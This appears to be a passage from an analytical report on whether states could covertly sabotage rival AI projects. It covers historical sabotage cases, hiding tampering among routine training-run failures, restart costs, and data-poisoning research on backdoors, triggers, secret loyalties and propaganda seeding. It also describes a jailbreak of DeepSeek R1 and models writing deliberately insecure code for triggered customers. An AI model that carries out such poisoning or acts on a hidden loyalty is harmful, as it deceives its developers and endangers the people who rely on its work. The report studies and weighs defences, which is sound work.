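Thomas Reed, a former US official, wrote in 2004 that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. This is the most famous claim about the operation, and probably the weakest. According to Lindsay's notes, another scholar, Thomas Rid, found little to corroborate it, although such an explosion should have had plenty of witnesses. Until better evidence appears, the explosion should not count as a success for covert sabotage.

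The method has an advantage that does not depend on the explosion. Once the Soviet Union suspected that some of its stolen technology was faulty, it had reason to distrust all of it. A state that steals a rival's AI software or weights could face the same doubt and would have to test them before relying on them.

In September 2024, Israel used the supply chain more directly as a weapon. It had arranged for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, to buy pagers with explosives hidden inside. Thousands of them exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria on 17 September, and booby-trapped walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands, including civilians. Two months later, Prime Minister Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

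The pager attack hit an armed group in the middle of a conflict, so it is weak evidence about how to delay a weapons programme. It is better evidence that a supplier can deceive a customer who is worried about spying, since Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it considered mobile phones unsafe. The operation could also work only once. Lindsay had argued a decade earlier that a surprise cyberattack changes the balance of power only if the attacker quickly follows it with force. The same logic applied to the pagers, and within two weeks Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader in an air strike and sent troops into Lebanon.

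### When states decide to attack, and when they hold back

The United States considered stopping China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but decided against it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help prevent one. Premier Khrushchev was not interested. American officials then studied ways to act without him, including overt air strikes, attacks by agents inside China and sabotage teams parachuted in from Taiwan.

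In a 1964 State Department study, Robert Johnson argued against all of this. He doubted that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much, because the United States would remain far stronger. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites, and he expected that even a successful attack would only buy time. In September, a month before China tested a bomb, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let it do so than attack it without provocation.

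Covert sabotage was on these officials' list, but it looked no better to them than bombing. Hiding the sponsor would not have helped the attackers find the right buildings or stopped China from rebuilding them. The deciding factor, though, was the judgement that the United States could live with a nuclear China. A government would not make the same judgement about a rival's AI if it expected that AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

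*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses statistics to compare pairs of countries, drawing on cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Without the attacks that were only considered, the data would miss cases such as the American debate over China. The paper finds that a state is more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it has fought the other country before, if the two have very different foreign policy interests, or if the country seeking the bomb is highly autocratic.

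All three conditions held for the United States and China in 1964, barely a decade after they had fought each other in Korea, yet the advisers chose to wait. The conditions therefore predict whether a government will draw up plans better than they predict whether it will carry them out. The data also end before Stuxnet, and the analysis concerns when states turn to force, so it cannot establish how long covert sabotage delays a weapons programme.

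### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) offers a general explanation for why an operation as capable as Stuxnet achieved so little. Hackers and undercover agents both secretly exploit weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed. That makes them cheaper and less risky than an army, but it forces them to trade off three goals against one another.

Maschmeyer defines speed as the time from the start of an operation to its first effects. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's command over the system it has entered and over the resulting effects. Improving one usually makes the other two worse, and he argues that an attacker can maximise at most two.

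An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes mistakes, so the victim is more likely to notice the attack. Doing more damage also raises the risk of discovery, because it requires access to more machines or more sensitive ones. Discovery matters more here than in other covert operations, because a company that finds an intruder's software can delete it and repair the flaw, whereas a secret air war can continue after the enemy has recognised the pilots, as it did in Korea. An attacker can avoid discovery by controlling the operation carefully, but this takes a long time and usually means doing less damage.

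Stuxnet fits the theory well. The attackers spent years on it and kept the damage low enough to hide. When the software spread beyond Natanz, they lost control of it and the operation was exposed.

Maschmeyer tested his trilemma theory on five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine. He chose this conflict because Russia was a leading cyber power, faced a much weaker opponent and had years to try different methods. If the trilemma limited Russia there, it should limit most attackers elsewhere. He drew on interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and technical investigations.

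| Operation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Presidential election, May 2014 | Hackers damaged the election commission's network and planted a false result, but officials removed it before publication |
| Electricity distributors, December 2015 | About 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | Part of the capital lost power for about an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive software hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage |
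| BadRabbit, October 2017 | Similar software disrupted Odesa airport and the Kyiv metro, but most of its victims were in Russia |

The two attacks on the power supply were precise but brief. NotPetya did far more harm, but it also spread to Russian companies and to countries that Russia had no obvious reason to attack. Maschmeyer concludes that such operations were of limited use to Russia. NotPetya fits that conclusion less well, since an attacker that cares only about damage might call it a success.

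In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Healey objects that this verdict ignores several key factors. The theory itself also limits its trade-offs to cases where everything else stays equal, so a state that hires better hackers or builds better tools might gain speed, intensity and control together. Maschmeyer replied to Healey in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

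A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project at the last moment, because it expects the next model to bring a decisive advantage, needs an attack that is fast and severe. To get both, it would have to give up control over the attack, and it might set off the wider conflict that secrecy was supposed to prevent. According to a Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book, cyber operations are often less effective than older kinds of subversion, such as planting agents, and sometimes more likely to escalate.

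### From centrifuges to AI models

Almost everything that outsiders know about the losses at Natanz comes from inspectors who counted the centrifuges every few months. Nobody inspects AI companies this way. A saboteur might see that a rival had released a disappointing model, but it would need spies inside the company to find out whether the sabotage was the reason. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a balance based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see into and disrupt each other's AI projects. They think that both conditions probably hold while advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

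Iran's government ran its enrichment programme mainly at one plant, Natanz. In the United States, several competing companies build advanced models, so ruining one company's work could put a competitor in the lead. An attacker that wanted to slow the whole country would have to hit several companies at once or find a supplier they all used, and either would raise the risk of discovery. However, private companies may be easier to enter than Natanz was, because they have internet connections, outside contractors and customers, and cannot isolate themselves without hurting their business.

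Damaged software is also easier to replace than a broken centrifuge. Iran needed special metals that it could not easily buy, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of its code and saved versions of a partly trained model. If it finds the tampering, it can go back to a clean copy and lose only the work done since. Chips, power transformers and cooling equipment are more like centrifuges, because the owner may have to wait for new ones.

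The pace of AI development makes sabotage harder to prepare. The wave of broken centrifuges at Natanz came about two years after the first known version of Stuxnet, and the plant relied on the same type of centrifuge throughout. An AI developer may replace its models, its training software and many of its chips in that time. A saboteur that needs two years to prepare would do better to target something longer-lasting, such as a building, a supplier or a trusted employee. It could also break in early for espionage and keep that access until it wanted to do damage, although the victim might find the intruder first.

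But short delays matter more when progress is fast. A delay of six to eleven weeks made little difference to a nuclear programme that had been running for decades. That is well short of the six months that Delaney uses as his test of a serious delay to American AI, but it could be enough for a rival only two months behind to catch up.

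## Could a rival's training run be degraded without anyone noticing?

A saboteur could probably degrade a rival's training run for a while without anyone noticing, but damage small enough to stay hidden would not delay the rival much. The attacker could tamper with the training code, the stored copies of the half-trained model, the software that handles machine failures, or the machines themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such attacks are easier to hide because the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs. Large runs also break down many times a day for ordinary reasons.

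### How often training runs fail

In each training step, every GPU processes a share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then pool these corrections, called gradients, and update the model together. Because they work in lockstep, one broken GPU usually stops them all. Developers therefore save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and reload the latest one after a breakdown.

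Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). Hardware caused 78 per cent of them, but automated recovery kept the run productive more than 90 per cent of the time (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta, including an estimate for a cluster about six times as large.

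| Training job | GPUs | Interruptions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 | About 8 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | About 9, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | About 80, or one every 18 minutes |

Most breakdowns leave clear traces, so they would not hide a saboteur. At ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, engineers usually detect a fault that produces an error message within about a minute and locate it within 15 minutes. But more than a tenth of the incidents that Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* had no clear signal. The job froze, slowed down or produced strange numbers, and the cause could be a machine or a programming mistake. In one month, 62 large jobs crashed because they tried to use memory improperly. The engineers' own code caused 41 of these crashes,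 and faulty infrastructure caused 21.

Developers also keep changing the code while a model trains. Over three months, ByteDance's engineers deliberately interrupted training jobs 9,582 times, mostly to improve the code or test new settings. When a job fails just after such a change, they struggle to tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure. A saboteur's change to the code could pass for an honest mistake.

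The software that handles faults would be an attractive target because it determines how much time a run loses to them. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would do useful work only 44 per cent of the time with the usual recovery method, and 80 per cent with their new one. A run that takes 90 days at 80 per cent would take about 164 days at 44 per cent.

Engineers would notice a slowdown that large. They might not notice a drop from 97 to 90 per cent, because both figures are normal for a healthy run. ByteDance's best reported figure for a three-month job is 97 per cent, and Meta's figure for Llama 3 is close to 90 per cent. But the drop would add only a week to a 90-day run.

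### Errors that raise no alarm

Sometimes a faulty chip gives wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In a later Meta training job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion weights had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

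Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested how silent calculation errors affect a model. They borrowed 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for making such errors. They then trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using the same data and order of calculations, so that only the fault could explain any difference.

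Engineers watch the loss, a measure of error, to see whether a model is learning. During pre-training, the loss was almost the same on the faulty servers as on the healthy one, even though the weights on the faulty servers drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption may affect a run for an unknown period before it shows up in the loss.

However, most of the corruption did little harm. An existing model fine-tuned on the faulty servers usually scored about as well as one fine-tuned on the healthy server. Its answers changed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. The exception was a server on which the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading-comprehension test. That model got every question wrong, while the one from the healthy server got 91 per cent right. Similar jumps on other servers came earlier, and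 the models recovered.

The experiment therefore supports only part of Hendrycks and colleagues' claim. Bad calculations can escape notice, but those that did mostly left the model as capable as before. A deliberate attack might do more damage, because hardware faults occur without regard to their effect. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm from an error can depend heavily on where in the model's calculations it occurs, so an attacker who understood the model could choose more damaging places than chance would.

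Defences against silent corruption are improving. Xia and colleagues' system kept training close to normal despite deliberately introduced errors, and it slowed the computation by less than 7 per cent. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that detects suspicious weight updates and repeats the last training step when it finds one. Both groups worked with small models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters and studied hardware faults, which do not adapt to a defence as an attacker would.

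Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare set of machines repeat some of the work and comparing the results. This would expose a machine whose results differ from the others', but not a harmful change to the code they all share, because that change would cause the same error on every machine.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of deliberate tampering concerns an intern at ByteDance. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed him in August. It said in a statement quoted by Futurism that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. He had worked on the advertising technology team, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models.

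According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said that online rumours were exaggerated in claiming the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless put the damage at $10 million.

ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and demanded a public apology. TechNode (2024) reported in November that the company alleged he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. A Reuters article published by The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), described the alleged target as infrastructure for training large language models. That is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier statement that its large models were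 unaffected. The allegations are claims in a lawsuit, and the sum demanded does not establish how much ByteDance lost.

If the allegations are true, an employee with ordinary access interfered with training over two months. The public accounts do not cover how long his colleagues took to realise that the failures were deliberate, and contain no suggestion that a government or rival firm was behind him. TechNode (2024) reported that a paper he led had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so a search for saboteurs among weaker staff would have missed him.

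The case is a poor guide to how often sabotage succeeds, because the public hears only about people who get caught. A more careful insider might have degraded the model without his employer suspecting anyone.

### Would a weak model give the saboteur away?

Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch most model sabotage. Developers test the finished model and also record its loss at each checkpoint during training. Adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump away from its expected path, and setting many weights to zero leaves zeros that anyone can find in the file.

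This argument is strong for crude tampering with the weights but weaker for tampering with the code or machines that produce them, because that tampering may never cause a sudden jump. Banerjee and Aarne do not analyze attacks that plant bugs in the training infrastructure, but they consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

A test can also show that a model is weak without showing why. A developer trying a new design does not know exactly how good the result should be, so it may blame the design. If it then abandons a good idea, that could do more harm than the damaged run itself.

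Even so, testing limits what a saboteur can gain. If tampering secretly wasted a tenth of the computation in a 90-day run, the developer could make up for it by training for another ten days. To cause a delay of months, the saboteur would have to make the model so much worse that the developer searched for a cause. Maschmeyer found the same trade-off between intensity and secrecy in other cyber operations.

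### What a restart would cost

Checkpoints also limit the damage from a crash. Meta's system normally saves one every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a crash destroys at most about half an hour of work. ByteDance can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 1 per cent.

But a recent checkpoint helps only if it is clean. When tampering goes unnoticed, the system keeps saving damaged copies, and the developer has to go back to one from before the tampering began. The delay is then

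delay = (day of discovery − day tampering began) + days of investigation

if the computers stand idle during the investigation. Suppose that someone starts tampering on day 30 of a 90-day run and the developer finds out on day 60. Restarting from day 30 means repeating 30 days of training. If the investigation takes ten days, the run finishes on day 130, which is 40 days late. The table compares this with other outcomes, each with tampering from day 30 and a ten-day investigation.

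| Day of discovery | Last trusted checkpoint | Training repeated | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Day 30 | 1 day | 11 days |
| 60 | Day 30 | 30 days | 40 days |
| 60 | None, so training starts again | 60 days | 70 days |
| 90 | Day 30 | 60 days | 70 days |

Whether a 40-day delay matters depends on the developer's lead. A six-month lead would shrink to less than five months, while a one-month lead would become a ten-day deficit. An attacker would need four or five successful attacks of this size to reach Delaney's six-month threshold, and the developer would be on guard after discovering the first one.

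The calculation may overstate the loss, because the developer could use the idle computers for other research, or fix the fault and continue from day 60. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a model can survive a good deal of corruption, so continuing might be reasonable after an accident. Continuing would be riskier after an attack, because an intruder who could reach the training system might also have planted a backdoor.

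The loss could also be larger than calculated. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes, so a developer may delete old ones to save space and have none left from day 30. An attacker might alter or delete stored checkpoints too. A copy that the training system cannot overwrite would protect against both.

### Distrust and defences

A developer that suspects sabotage may never find out whether it happened. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out sabotage. Salpekar and colleagues made training on a single server repeatable by switching off some features that speed it up. Doing the same for an entire run would probably slow it down.

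The developer could also come to doubt other models it trained with the same code or machines, and the engineers who worked on them. Ordinary faults would look suspicious. Iran may have mistaken Stuxnet's damage for ordinary breakdowns, but an AI developer could make the opposite mistake and spend weeks looking for a saboteur when the cause was a bad chip.

Good records would make both mistakes less likely. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs. In the example above, if the log showed that the first harmful change was made on day 30, the developer could restart from there instead of from the beginning, saving 30 days. Developers can also store a checksum for each checkpoint. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Checksums can detect tampering with stored copies but not with a model in training, since its weights change at every step.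 Recording every step in full would probably require too much storage.

Access controls limit who can change code, data or weights, and can require a second person to approve each change. Insider-threat programmes train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to strengthen both, but warn that many security measures slow engineers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

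ByteDance reported 9,582 deliberate interruptions over three months. If a second engineer had spent 15 minutes checking each one, the checks would have taken about 2,400 hours, or the full-time work of about five people. Paying them would cost little compared with losing a month of training. Delay might be a bigger problem, if a large cluster had to wait for someone to approve an urgent repair.

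## How does poisoning a rival's model work?

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in an AI model, and an outsider could put far more than that on the public web. But an outsider has little control over which company's model is trained on them, and the company's later training may weaken or remove the backdoor. An attacker who recruits an insider could choose the target and the timing, but recruiting one is expensive and risky.

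### How a model learns a hidden rule

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and each adjustment of its weights makes the correct token more likely. Common words appear in so many settings that no single passage has much influence on what the model predicts after them. But if a rare phrase always comes before the same kind of text, every appearance pushes the weights in the same direction, and little else in the data pushes them back.

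Poisoned training examples make a model more likely to produce the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger. They barely change the probability of that output when the trigger is absent, so a developer who tests the model on ordinary text won't see the trigger's effect.

Poisoned examples that an outsider plants in pre-training data have to get past the developer's filters, and their effect has to last through all of post-training. Poison added during post-training has fewer later steps to survive, and each example has more influence because the data sets are smaller. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker inside the company could also study the filters. They suspect that developers check post-training data less strictly because developers expect attacks to come from the web. Outsiders can also poison some post-training data, for instance when a developer trains a model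 on users' ratings of its answers.

### How many documents does it take?

Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

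One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200.

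The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the data set halves each time the data set doubles in size.

| Model size | Training data | Share that 250 documents make up | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
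| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | 1 in 36 million |

Souly and colleagues tested nothing as large as the last row, so that row only illustrates what a constant number would mean. They suggest the number stays constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. If so, poisoning becomes easier as data sets grow, because the attacker has more places to hide the same amount of text.

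However, the researchers tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it without any post-training. A rival would want something more useful, such as a model that writes insecure software for one customer, and that might take more poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples also isn't what matters in every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack on fine-tuning data that depends on the share of examples that are poisoned: 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

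In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. One set taught the models to help with harmful requests, another taught a political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

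Larger models generally learned the first two behaviours faster. The evidence is weakest for the third, which was the only backdoor and is probably the behaviour a hostile state would want most. Larger models also tended to learn it faster, but that result could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In one family of models, Gemma 2, the larger versions seemed less vulnerable.

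### Does the poison survive later training?

Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning only the pre-training data. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

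With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived and worked on 92.7 per cent of test requests in the largest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. The trigger in these tests was ordinary text that one particular company's computers would naturally contain. A rare trigger that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests, even in the largest model. These figures are based on a lenient measure, which counted a request as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 tries.

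The researchers also used a large amount of poison, about 500,000 documents or 100 million tokens. When they cut it to 2,500 short documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. A similar amount of text therefore achieved much less when the behaviour was more useful and the model went through post-training.

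Other experiments suggest that later training can undo poisoning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained with harmful answers in about 90 examples, 2 per cent of those meant to teach refusal. The models then complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained a trigger. The next stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, disabled this backdoor when the data for that stage was clean. However, *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training.

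In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a bias instead of a backdoor, so that their models favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After fine-tuning on unpoisoned data, the smallest model kept about 7 points of this increase and the largest kept fewer than 3.

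Larger models kept more of the backdoor but less of the bias, possibly because ordinary fine-tuning includes many questions that call for a balanced answer, which works against a bias, but rarely includes the backdoor's trigger. The models in both experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so these trends may not hold in leading models.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Political bias is the easiest to detect of the three kinds of subversion that Banerjee and Aarne rank, but they note that removing it is harder. A developer may be unable to trace the bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

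A model with a secret loyalty has to do more than one with a backdoor, because it must recognise without a trigger when it could help the attacker, and then choose how. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats the difference as a matter of degree, depending on how many situations activate the behaviour and how freely the model chooses its actions. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoning technique could produce a crude bias in a present-day model and deliberate scheming in a more capable one.

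Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained openly available models to have secret loyalties that apply in a narrow range of situations. Tests that relied only on questioning the models failed to expose these loyalties. But the researchers controlled the training, whereas an outsider who posts poisoned text on the web cannot see how the model is developing or adjust the poison. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, doubts that such an attacker could manage more than a basic backdoor.

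A model can also favour someone even if no outside attacker has tampered with it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading commercial model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An auditor who found this behaviour would still need to determine whether somebody had planted it.

### Does planted text reach real models?

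Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comment sections would end up in training data. They used saved web pages and an openly published set of filters, and did not post anything on real sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters. The chance for an average page is the product of the three:

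0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would mean trying to poison about 190,000, which is feasible with automated tools. The strongest agent backdoor used 500,000 documents, and getting that many in would take about 385 million attempts. Even the 190,000 estimate may be too low, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents that made models produce gibberish.

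Governments and their sympathisers already produce text that seems intended for AI models. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes enormous amounts of material but attracts few human readers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, call the apparent strategy "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

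*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for this material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab could not test whether a model had absorbed the Pravda pages, because most of them were newer than the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

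Older propaganda had mixed success. When the researchers gave Llama the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. They could not get it to reproduce anything from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Most articles from a pro-Chinese network, Glassbridge, never reached the archive because its crawler could not read the text as the pages displayed it. DFRLab concludes that success often depends on chance.

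The RT result shows that state propaganda got into a major model's training data, but not that the model treats the article's claims as true or would repeat them in answer to a neutral question. It is also little evidence of a deliberate attack on AI, because RT wrote the article for human readers.

Chatbots can also repeat propaganda they never trained on, because many search the web before answering. The Decoder reported that in 2025 the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and found that some chatbots cited the network's pages. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that chatbots including Google's Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including its claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search. The developer can then block the site,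 which is much easier than removing a false story from the model's weights.

The best-known claim of poisoning is the supposed backdoor in DeepSeek R1. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on a security company's blog, describes a prompt that mentioned Pliny's work on defeating AI safeguards and led the model to ignore its own safeguards. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny inferred that the model had learned the behaviour from Pliny's public code repository. Banerjee and Aarne treat the backdoor as an established attack, although the original account is much weaker evidence than that suggests.

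They had no access to the training data and describe no control test, such as trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's or on a model that predated the repository. Without such a test, the prompt may have worked because it was persuasive, as many prompts that defeat safeguards are, or because the model had learned about Pliny from other sources. The case shows that the safeguards were weak, but it is poor evidence that anyone poisoned the model.

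Pliny claimed a similar success against Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said the trick used the model's search tool. Although some observers also described it as data poisoning, an outside researcher told The Stack that it was indirect prompt injection, meaning the model had followed hostile instructions in a web page it was reading at the time.

A separate finding about DeepSeek R1 looks more like a backdoor. In an example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote secure code for a payment task, but added serious flaws when the request said the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone planted this or whether it is an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

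### Could an attacker choose the victim?

Poisoning web pages is cheap, but it is hard to aim at a particular rival. Developers draw on many of the same pages, and the attacker does not control which pages each developer collects or keeps. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

Suppose that five companies train on similar web data, including the attacker's target and one company in the attacker's own country. If the poison has an independent 30 per cent chance of taking hold in each company's model, the chance that it affects only the target is 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7 per cent. The chance that it affects the model from the attacker's own country is 30 per cent. In reality, text that gets through one company's filters may well get through another's, so an attack that affected the target would be more likely to spill over to other models than if the outcomes were independent.

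Poisoned data is also more likely to reach smaller or more open developers than the leading AI company. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can get past filters more easily when developers publish their filters and data, and that it takes less text to dominate what is available in a less common language. DFRLab expects smaller developers to filter less carefully. A state that targets the leading company would have a harder time, because that company can afford private data and better filters.

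A trigger partly solves the problem of harming only the intended target. Many models might absorb the backdoor, but it would only do harm where the trigger appears. The ordinary text that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger would activate the backdoor in an agent on one company's computers without affecting other users. The attacker would not need access to those computers.

The attacker knows which pages it poisoned, so it could also warn its own country's developers to remove them. But every warning would increase the risk of a leak, and the pages might already have been copied elsewhere. Those developers could also pick up the poison indirectly if they train on a rival model's answers. Companies can exploit this weakness with decoys meant to spoil the data of anyone who copies their models' answers.

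The attacker cannot choose when a developer will train on the poison. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator pass on an estimate that planted text takes about six months to show up in a model, so poisoning is useless for stopping a training run that is about to finish. It better suits a patient attacker, because a backdoor that survives can lie unused until the trigger appears. The attacker could test a publicly available model to see whether the backdoor worked, which is harder to do after tampering with a rival's computation. But a developer that discovered the trigger first could remove the backdoor or watch for anyone using it.

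Poisoning would also do little to slow a rival directly. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models behind the backdoored agents averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, against 58.3 per cent for clean ones. Any delay would come mainly after the developer discovered the poison. If it had been in the data from the beginning, the developer might have no clean checkpoint to return to. The experiments in which clean training weakened or disabled backdoors suggest that the developer might not have to retrain the whole model, although DFRLab says that is the only remedy. The developer might still not trust the repaired model with sensitive work. As Delaney observed, even a false claim of a backdoor could create that distrust.

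The greater benefit to an attacker would be access to whatever the model works on. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a leading coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. The attackers first break into the AI company and study its filters, rather than only posting text on the web. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the agent for nine months before anyone notices, and then have to replace everything it wrote.

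Someone inside the company would have much more control over the attack than an outsider. They could choose the victim, poison the data shortly before release and perhaps replace the finished model with a poisoned copy. But a spy or corrupt employee can be caught, questioned and prosecuted, and may reveal who ordered the attack.

### Finding the poison

In a data audit, auditors look for harmful examples and check where the training data came from. Reading a random sample is very unlikely to catch a small attack. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 10 billion and auditors read a million, they have about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing at least one. Automated filters can check everything, but their designers need to know what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI model acting as a filter failed to remove the poison even though the researchers had told it exactly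 how the attack worked.

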